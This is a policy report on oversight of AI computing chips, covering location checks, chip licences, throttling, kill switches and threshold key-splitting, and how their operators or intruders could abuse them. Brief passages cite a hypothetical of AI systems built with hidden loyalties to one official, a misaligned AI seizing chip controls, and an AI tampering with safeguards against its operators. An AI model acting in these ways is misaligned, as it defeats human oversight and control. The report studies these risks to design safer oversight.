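# Designing oversight of AI computing power so that its operators cannot abuse it

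## What compute oversight is and how its operators could misuse it

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Compute oversight is any arrangement by which someone other than the user monitors, verifies or restricts the use of AI chips. Its operator is whoever runs it, which could be a government agency, a chipmaker, a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing time), a treaty body, or a person who holds one of the cryptographic keys on which the system depends. Advocates of oversight want to restrain people who would build or use AI dangerously. This requires giving the operator the power to see other people's computing and, in some proposals, to stop it. The operator can abuse that power.

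### Why chips are a handle

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard case for overseeing compute, though they credit T. Hwang, who wrote in 2018, with being among the first to recognize compute's importance. AI developers need data and algorithms as well as compute, but data and algorithms are information, which anyone can easily copy once someone publishes it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

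Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from or accompany this. Outsiders can detect a large AI project because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips that data centres use for AI, and the Dutch firm ASML alone built the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to a single manufacturer, TSMC. A regulator who wants to reach every leading AI laboratory can therefore start with a handful of companies.

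Compute oversight becomes less effective over time because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. Some narrow systems never needed much compute in the first place. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable systems at any moment will still need the most compute, as long as increasing scale keeps improving performance. Their argument supports oversight of frontier models but hardly applies to small ones.

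### Keys, firmware and attestation

Most proposals rely on digital signatures. A computer generates two long numbers together, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. The owner can use the private key to compute a signature for any message, which is a short string that nobody else can feasibly produce. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly that message.

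Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls basics such as its speed and its links to other chips. A chipmaker can build its public key into the hardware. The chip then uses that key to check the firmware's signature when it powers up, and loads only firmware the maker has signed. This protects the owner from hackers, but it also prevents the owner from changing the firmware. Whoever holds the maker's private signing key can change it on every chip that accepts updates.

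Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check which firmware a chip has loaded. Each chip has its own private key, and the maker signs the matching public key to certify that it belongs to a genuine chip. The checker sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its loaded firmware (a short value that changes if the firmware changes at all) and signs it together with the random number. The checker then verifies the maker's signature and the chip's, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware. Because the random number is new each time, a cheat cannot replay an old answer. If the firmware records the chip's work, the signed message can cover that record too.

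A successful attestation shows only that the firmware is on the approved list, not that it is harmless, so the safeguard depends heavily on who draws up the list. A thief who extracts a chip's private key can also forge any attestation from that chip.

### Reporting, verification and enforcement

An operator may receive reports about computing, check whether they are true, or stop the computing. These functions call for different operators and give them different powers, and a system can perform one without the others.

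Reporting is the most modest form of compute oversight, and it already exists. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can track where the company's processors are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia operates the tool and a government agency benefits from it. Both learn who has which chips and where, which competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would also like to know. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a more demanding scheme, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run. Cloud providers would check the notice before granting access to the chips, so the reporting requirement would become a licence.

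Verification lets the operator check what a user has done instead of taking the user's word for it. The Board defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, such as how many chips a laboratory used or whether it ran the safety tests it promised. The operator could be an auditor, a treaty inspectorate or a rival state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on, prove or restrict how the chip is used. The party that defines the test decides who counts as compliant, so it can pass a friend and fail a rival. If its software collects more than the verdict requires, it also learns the rival's methods. States would fear a hidden backdoor in the checking hardware, so the Board wants several countries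 to audit it together. It is unsettled whether any of this would work between hostile states. Some experts cited by the Board estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

Enforcement mechanisms would let the operator control the chips directly. In one version that Sastry and colleagues describe, a chip would hold a signed licence with an expiry date. The regulator would renew the licence, the chipmaker would administer it, and the chip would slow down or stop if it lapsed. In another, chips would exchange data at full speed only within an authorised group, so that nobody could connect enough of them to train a very large model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks in each chip, each checking for a current authorisation, so that an attacker could not bypass the control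 by defeating a single block. Sastry and colleagues stress that the feasibility of such mechanisms is unproven.

An expiring licence gives a regulator more power than the word "off-switch" suggests, because the regulator can stop a user by declining to renew, without sending a command. The Center for Data Innovation, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), objected that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computing clusters unilaterally, and that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same.

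### Four routes to capture

Capture occurs when the operators of an oversight system, or people who gain influence over them, use an oversight power for a purpose other than its stated one, even if no one commits a crime.

**A lawful operator widens the purpose.** Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 to help establish where equipment operates, shows how a tool's reach can grow. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it now covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add a Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which would require location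 tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. None of this is abuse, and the stated aim is still to stop smuggling. But within about a year the tool has gone from a product to a condition of business, and the rules it serves are easy to change. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that US law lets the Commerce Department block or allow advanced chip exports without congressional input. An administration that wanted leverage in a trade dispute would already have the same location records available.

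**An insider misuses access.** Oversight of AI chips is too new to have produced a well-documented case of insider misuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical one, in which the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under a single authority in 2030 and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including the military's, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. The ending is extreme, but the scenario begins with an ordinary situation in which an official has lawful authority over compute and his colleagues gradually lose the means to see what he does with it.

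**The regulated industry gains influence over the regulator.** In 2025, Eastland reports, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that stripped the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Lobbying a legislature is legal and differs from capturing an agency, but a company that can get a measure dropped from a bill can also press an agency for favourable details in a rule. Chipmakers would have a particular reason to do this with chip controls, because they could benefit from them commercially. Sastry and colleagues mention that chipmakers could use remote enforcement to police their own terms of service, and *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* develops the same worry,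 that controls which governments justify by safety could end up mainly protecting commercial intellectual property.

**An outsider could seize the oversight system.** The US National Security Agency's Clipper Chip was an encryption chip designed to give the government access through copies of the keys, which officials would hold in escrow. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* recalls that after the chip's introduction in 1993, security researchers found flaws that could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the researchers found flaws rather than an actual break-in. Taking over the controls on AI chips would give an intruder more power. Someone who stole a firmware signing key could issue an update that every chip would accept as genuine, and could then disable the data centres of a competitor or a country.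 Sastry and colleagues add that the intruder might be a misaligned AI system.

### What is at stake

How much a captured oversight system could do depends on how much compute comes to matter. Forethought, a research organisation, makes the most alarming case that it will matter a great deal. Its April 2025 report considers AI far more capable than the systems of that time, which could surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. If each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain, a leading company could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030. If everybody had such systems, rivals would check one another and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. The danger arises when only a few people have them, which Forethought calls exclusive access.

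Forethought expects access to advanced AI to narrow for several reasons. Rising costs will leave fewer organisations at the frontier, and a government may merge the survivors into one project for security. Leaders within each project may keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves, and fewer employees will need to use AI systems once those systems do the research. The report also lists ways a front-runner could extend its lead, such as lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. An operator of compute oversight could use its power over chips to restrict or sabotage competitors. If it could halt other people's chips and leave its own running, it would have exclusive access without having to build the best system.

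The remedies are rules, technical enforcement and the spreading of power. Forethought wants AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against a project's own senior executives. It wants several independent groups, including legislators from all major parties, to know what the systems can do and how much compute goes to whom. These groups should also have access to the strongest capabilities, or at least to the records of their use. It advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Part of this is itself compute oversight, since someone has to report where the compute goes. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that other powerful people would resist losing some of them, such as shared decision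 rights, and that many who might seize power are opportunists who would never try without an easy opening.

Decentralists accept the risks of spreading computing power widely because they think central control is more dangerous. They argue that a regime strong enough to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands would have to be severe, and would govern a resource on which whole economies increasingly depend, so whoever ran it would hold more power than anyone it restrained. Legal limits would bind these operators only while they accepted them, and a government already sliding away from democracy could use the regime to make its own rule permanent. Kellerman raises an international version of this worry in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, arguing that letting the United States track AI chips and disable them remotely would transfer enormous power to one country, and that the rest of the world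 may not allow it.

### The guardrails of 2024

Sastry and colleagues end their paper with five guardrails against such misuse. One would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from oversight. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, large enough to trigger the identity checks in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would have cost at least $100 million in rented computing power. No individual or university laboratory works on that scale. They concede that the boundary may become less clear if people learn to train large models on linked gaming chips.

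Their next guardrail is to build in privacy. An ideal check would show the regulator only whether the rules had been followed, much as the "information barriers" of nuclear arms control let inspectors confirm a fact about a warhead without learning its design. Regulators should also reserve controls on compute for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, because fines and lawsuits are enough for lesser harms. They should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. Legislators should limit by statute the kinds of control, the information officials may demand and the firms they may regulate, and back those limits with judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports.

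These guardrails help most against an operator who expands oversight beyond its original purpose, because people harmed by the change can challenge it in court under a statute. Privacy techniques reduce what an insider could leak. Neither would stop a thief with a signing key, or a government that had stopped obeying its courts, as long as the chips would carry out any command signed with the key.

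## Limiting what the hardware can do

An operator cannot use a power that the chip does not have, whether the operator is an honest official, a thief or a lawless government. This is the argument for a narrow affordance, a mechanism that can do one stated thing and that its operator cannot turn to other uses. For example, if a mechanism can only tell a server roughly how far away the chip is, nobody can use it to shut down a rival's data centre, even with the keys.

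An operator's discretion depends on what it can make a chip do and on whether it can choose which chips are affected. The more drastic power is often not the more selective one. A switch that stopped every AI chip in the world at once would be drastic, but useless for harassing one company. A licence that each chip must renew separately looks milder, but it would make such harassment easy because the operator could refuse renewals for that company's chips alone.

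*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close engineers are to building them. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a product. The ratings are based on published literature rather than tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for six mechanisms. Whether the operator can single out one user follows from how each design works.

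| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Can the operator single out one user? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A server's random number and the chip's signed reply | A limit on how far away the chip can be | It can report one user but cannot stop the chip | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Cluster-size cap | A fixed limit, or a list of chips that may work together | Slow links to chips outside the group | No, with one limit for all; yes, if it approves each group | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits outside it |
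| Region lock | A location check and a map of permitted places | The chip runs or stops | It can exclude a country, but hardly one building | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Device-specific licence | A number from one chip and a signed licence for that number | That chip runs until it uses up the licence | Yes | Requires R&D |
| Throttling | A signed order, or a detector on the chip | A slower chip | Yes, if the order can name a chip | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
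| Off-switch for all chips | One signature that every chip accepts | All chips run, or all stop | No | Requires R&D |

### Location checks

In a ping-based location check, the operator runs servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

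If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, which puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. In a vacuum it travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. An operator who worries about cheating should use the larger figure, because a smuggler could relay the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. When nobody is cheating, the chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables take detours, routers add delays and signing takes time. Each extra millisecond before the reply arrives adds 100 kilometres to the limit in fibre and 150 in a vacuum.

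Whether this is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the places to be ruled out. A circle of 1,500 kilometres around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City, but the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. The same reply to a landmark in Taipei would not rule out the mainland, because its coast is less than 200 kilometres away. The reply would have to arrive within about 1.2 milliseconds to do that, and the chip could need much of that time for signing. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

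The operator learns which chip replied, that it was switched on and connected at that moment, and the farthest it could be from each landmark. Over months this becomes a record of when each chip was running and whether it moved. The operator does not learn what program the chip was running, what data it held, which model it was training or who was using it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use processors abroad without importing any components. The US Commerce Department's rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, address this remote use separately.

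In this check, delay makes a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing makes it look nearer unless someone extracts its private key and puts it in another device close to the landmark. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

Ansari reports an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than a million dollars over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious, judging the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but with significant shortcomings that policymakers have mostly ignored. It still prefers pings, backed by physical inspections, to the alternatives it compared, such as inspections by video or post. It would also make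 a single body responsible for knowing where every chip ought to be, even after several resales. This would keep smugglers from hiding behind a chain of owners, but it would also create a single list of the world's controlled AI chips, which would be a valuable target for spies. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security to run the servers.

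### Region locks and cluster caps

A region lock stops a chip from working unless a recent location check places it in permitted territory. O'Gara and colleagues give the best argument for it. If the US government feared that smugglers were moving chips to China through third countries, it might forbid sales to those countries. But if chips would stop working once they reached China, companies could keep selling to everybody else.

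A region lock disables chips even when the location check is wrong. Anyone who can slow a data centre's traffic, such as a network carrier or the operator of the landmarks, can make a chip in a permitted place look too far away. Where the operator only collects reports, such a mistake leads to an inspection, but with a region lock the owner loses the use of the chips. The operator also decides which regions are allowed. A tool with a precision of several hundred kilometres could hardly pick out one building, but it could pick out a country, which is why Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative.

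Cluster-size caps slow the links between a chip and any chip outside its group. Ansari describes one version, from a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, that would keep traffic outside an approved group below one gigabyte per second. O'Gara and colleagues find such caps attractive because small-scale training and everyday use would continue as before.

If the manufacturer builds the same limit on how many chips can work together into every chip, the operator has no discretion to favour anyone. But some legitimate users, including AI companies that a regulator has decided to trust, need more chips than any useful limit would allow. Somebody then has to approve larger groups, and the operator can use those approvals to favour friends over rivals.

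Caps may also become less effective each year. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models. No one has worked out which speed limit would prevent the training of those models without hindering scientific computing.

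### Licences for one chip at a time

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the most detailed design for stopping chips, with thousands of separate security blocks on each chip. Each block controls a piece of the chip's logic and starts with an allowance of zero operations when the chip powers on. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and raises its allowance. Each operation it lets through lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the logic it controls. The design uses licences that run out instead of an order to switch off, because a smuggled chip behind a metal shield with no internet connection would never receive the order.

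Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Each block does something the chip needs in order to work, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, so tampering with one would risk breaking the chip. The paper describes a design, and its author has not built a chip with it.

Each licence fits one random number, so it works for one block of one chip on one occasion. A cheat therefore cannot copy it to other chips, and the authoriser decides about each chip separately and repeatedly. The allowance returns to zero at every restart, so even a chip with plenty left needs a new approval after a power cut. The random number does not identify the chip's owner, but each request has a source, and licences are useful against theft only if the authoriser can tell applicants apart. Otherwise it would license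 smuggled chips too.

A chip without a valid licence can be slowed rather than disabled. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own.

### Throttling

A chip that can be slowed by degrees gives its operator finer control. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes such a chip for a different danger, an AI system that acts against the people who run it. Such a system could tamper with software safeguards, and a complete shutdown would interrupt everything else on the machine. Slowing the chip would give people time to investigate.

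One proposal is to limit a chip through four controls on its memory. Three adjust the second-level cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, by changing its size, its delay or how much data it can deliver. The fourth limits how often each core can reach its own local memory. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip running typical language-model calculations, cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. A smaller cache slows the reading of prompts but barely affects the writing of answers, and a slower cache does the reverse. After a change, the chip settles within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. No one has tested this on a real chip, and the A100 is several generations old.

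Ma and Forzani value selectivity because it spares other users of the machine, but in a captured system it would make abuse harder to notice. A company will call its lawyers if its data centre stops, whereas if the data centre runs 15% slower, the company may blame its own software for months. The proposed controls have no interface that software can see, so that a rogue model cannot tamper with them, but this would also prevent the owner from looking up whether someone had turned them on. The owner could still time a standard calculation and notice that it took too long, though proving the cause would be harder.

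Much then depends on the trigger. A detector on the chip itself would give no outsider control to abuse, but it would need a reliable way to recognise dangerous behaviour, and none exists yet. The trigger could instead be a signed order from a trusted authority, though the proposal leaves open who that authority would be.

### Signals that reach every chip or none

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two if warning signs appear that AI is about to do something catastrophic. Industrial AI hardware would carry a small trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties.

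The signatures would be device-independent, meaning that the bodies would sign one message each week and every chip would accept it. The bodies could not practically authorise one chip without authorising them all, because any recipient could pass the signatures on. As an optional safeguard against secret distribution, Buterin suggests that the chip could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain. Such a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

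Under the all-or-nothing principle, the signal cannot distinguish between devices, so the operators could not use it to silence a critic, squeeze a competitor or extract a trade concession from one country without also stopping their allies' chips, and perhaps their own. Each week they can choose only whether everybody's industrial AI hardware runs, and the consequences of stopping it would be so severe that they would be unlikely to do so over a licensing dispute. Buterin contrasts this with a shutdown by law, which tends to acquire exemptions for militaries and their contractors. He also expects that the nuisance of connecting once a week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

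The principle holds only while the chips are alike. A state that kept older chips, or made its own without the trusted component, would carry on while others stopped. Buterin hopes random inspection would prevent this. Ordinary security advice also conflicts with the principle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief with one key cannot unlock them all. But separate keys also let the operators refuse to sign for one batch, which would single out a country or customer if the whole batch had gone to one. As long as batches correspond to particular countries or customers, a designer has to choose between limiting the damage from a stolen key and preventing the operators from discriminating.

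An all-or-nothing signal also cannot stop smuggled chips while leaving the others running, which is the use that most interests governments today. It suits an emergency pause, but export controls need a way to tell chips apart, and that ability brings the risk of abuse.

### What Washington is about to require

The rules now moving through Congress are at the mild end of this range. In May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters he planned a stronger bill that would both track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors with the Republican Bill Huizenga, includes only the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would let companies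 comply through inspections, their own attestations or pings.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a chip security mechanism, defined as any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The mechanism only has to show whether someone has diverted a chip, but the department can choose from a very broad range of means. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, worries more that the bill is too weak, because inspections would be "periodic" and a smuggler could move the chips back before an expected visit.

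Industry first objected that the bill was impractical, with the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that of course the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

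By November, the Senate's defence bill contained the Act, a measure to give Congress more say over chip exports, and another to press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final bill, which was the last approval its sponsors needed from lawmakers. The sources also said that the three measures had changed little. Congress has not yet published the text or passed the bill. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

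When Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it described optional software that only read data and could not change how a processor worked. TechSpot noted that the company could see its chips in a forbidden region but could not switch them off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install the software. It gave no starting date and, TecnoAndroid reports, did not explain exactly how it would verify location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system uses server data and communication delays, which would make it at least partly a ping-based check. Nvidia's own technical descriptions do not confirm this, so the claim should be treated with some caution.

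The tool is weaker against smuggling of older chips. Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can run the software without attestation, but its reports then depend on a program running on the customer's own server, so a dishonest customer could falsify them more easily.

China's government has treated even the prospect of such functions as a threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, though Congress had not passed any such requirement. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. A promise that a tracking function only reports location does little to reassure a buyer who cannot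 verify it.

### Whether a narrow function stays narrow

Fleet Intelligence can do little to a chip, but it collects a fairly wide range of data. Nvidia says the data covers the processors, their links to each other and the network, including power use and how busy the chips are, and its release notes mention fields for location. Ansari describes research in which software used much the same signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though the users were cooperative and not trying to hide anything. Nvidia does not say that it uses the data this way. But an operator who wanted to know which customers were training large models would have most of the data needed, and could start looking without changing anything on the chips.

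A firmware update can give a chip new functions, but only by using the circuits it already has. According to Ansari, the H100 contains counters for the number of operations, the traffic between chips and the power consumed, and with some additional logic a licence could set a maximum for each. Ma and Forzani note that processors can normally change their clock speeds, and that slowing some of those clocks in simulation cut performance by as much as 87%. Someone with the maker's signing key could therefore turn a chip that only reports into one that also slows down on command. Nvidia provides open-source code for the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on the customer's server, which lets outsiders see such a change in that part, but customers still could not refuse the change if using the software were a condition of doing business.

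The alternative is to put the function into fixed circuits that updates cannot change, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* does with its public keys. However, this also means that nobody can repair a mistake. The design tries to reduce this risk by using blocks small enough to be mathematically proven correct, and by putting several independent kinds of block on each chip so that one flaw does not unlock everything. The authoriser can still change its reasons for granting licences, because the blocks accept any valid licence. The paper suggests that later versions could log what each block had allowed and issue licences for particular models or approved tasks. Licences for particular models would let the authoriser control which models a chip may run, as well as whether it may run at all.

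Outsiders can abuse a surveillance function even when the law restricts its use. Many countries require phone companies to build in a way for police with a warrant to listen to a suspect's calls. Vodafone's Greek network had not bought the full system for this. But *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) recounts that a 2003 software upgrade had installed the underlying interception component in its switches, where it sat unused. Intruders turned it on and, for months around and after the 2004 Olympics, listened to the mobile phones of more than 100 people, including the prime minister. Engineers found the rogue software in March 2005 while investigating undelivered text messages.

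The second case involved systems in regular use. In late 2024 American officials said that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several US phone companies. China denied involvement. The FBI and the government's cyber defence agency reported that the group had stolen call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service can use such information to learn whom the police are watching, and a registry of chips under investigation for smuggling would be just as useful to the smugglers.

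The Greek case suggests that a dormant function can still be dangerous. Vodafone had never intended to use the component, and it did nothing until the intruders arrived. This is a reason to leave the ability to address single devices out of AI chips unless the purpose requires it, rather than build it in and promise restraint. AI chips differ from phone switches, and signed firmware and hardware keys make some intrusions harder, but neither safeguard helps against someone who has got inside the operator's own systems.

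What that person could do depends on the mechanism. An intruder in the landmark servers of a location check would get a map of the chips and could falsify some reports. Someone who stole the keys to a system of device-specific licences could keep smuggled chips running, but could not use the keys to stop other people's chips, because the keys only grant licences and the rightful authoriser could still grant them too. To stop those chips, the thief would have to destroy every copy of the keys or secretly drop chosen customers' requests from inside the licence service. With Buterin's weekly signature, withholding the signature from chosen customers would not work, because they could get the same signature from anybody else.

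## Splitting control of the keys

Some purposes need an authoriser who can tell one chip from another, and narrow functions cannot serve them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through signed licences. In its scheme, whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, and custody of the key is "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". One remedy is to divide the key among several holders so that nobody can use it alone.

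### Sharing a secret

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open together but no five can. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, because each possible group of five must lack the key to a different lock, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead divides the secret among them using points on a polynomial curve.

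Three points determine a parabola, so if the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, a person needs three points on the curve to find it. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover the number 7. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms the curve q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². The dealer calculates q(1) for holder 1, q(2) for holder 2, and so on, then gives each holder the remainder after dividing their result by a prime number, here 17. The five shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

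Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by calculating 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers, which depend only on which holders take part.

If holders 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out that the secret is 3 less than holder 3's share. But that share could be any of 17 values, all equally likely. If it is 10, the secret is 7, if it is 11, the secret is 8, and so on. The two holders therefore learn nothing about the secret. Real systems work the same way with primes of about 76 digits.

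If a key is split among five holders with a threshold of three, they can lose two shares and still recover it, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. Five full copies of the key would also protect against loss, but a thief would need to steal only one. The dealer can issue fresh shares of the same key by drawing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same point, so that a share stolen before the change doesn't combine with two stolen after it. However, the old shares still combine with each other, so three retired holders who kept theirs could recover the key. Shamir notes that a departing holder's share is gone only if he makes it inaccessible even to himself. The only complete fix is a new key, which for an AI chip means changing the public key that the chip trusts.

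### Signing without reassembling the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives can insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy. That risk may be acceptable for cheques, but it isn't for a key that governs a large share of the world's AI chips.

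A threshold signature avoids the problem because the holders never bring their shares together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method. A coordinator, who need not hold a share, runs it in two rounds:

1. The coordinator chooses at least k of the n holders. Each of them generates two random numbers for this signature only and sends the coordinator a commitment to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it.
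2. The coordinator sends each holder the message and everyone's commitments. From these and the group's public key, every holder computes the same number, called the challenge.
3. Each holder multiplies their share by their multiplier and by the challenge, adds a mask made from their random numbers, and returns the result.
4. The coordinator adds the results together.

In the example above, the total is r + c × (3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10), or r + c × 7, where r is the sum of the masks and c is the challenge. A single signer who knew the whole key would have computed the same total. The chip therefore needs only one public key and an ordinary signature check, and the signature doesn't show that several people took part.

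Splitting a key can still go wrong in several ways. If a single dealer creates the shares, the dealer can secretly keep the original key and sign alone for as long as the chips accept it. The holders can prevent this by generating the key jointly so that nobody ever has all of it, which seems the only sensible choice for compute oversight. A holder whom the coordinator has selected can also stall a signature by refusing to answer, though the coordinator can start again with others if enough of them are willing. A holder who signs whatever the coordinator sends adds no protection, because the coordinator is then making that holder's decisions.

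The chip could instead store every holder's public key and count separate signatures. This takes more space, but it shows who approved each message, which matters if holders are to be held accountable for abuse. It also prevents anyone from replacing a holder without changing the list on the chip. With a threshold signature, any k holders could transfer their signing power to a different group, and the chips would accept the new group's signatures without any change.

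### How many holders should sign

When a signature requires k of n key holders, any k of them can collude to produce one. Any n − k + 1 can block a signature by refusing to sign, since fewer than k holders then remain. Raising k therefore makes abuse harder but obstruction easier.

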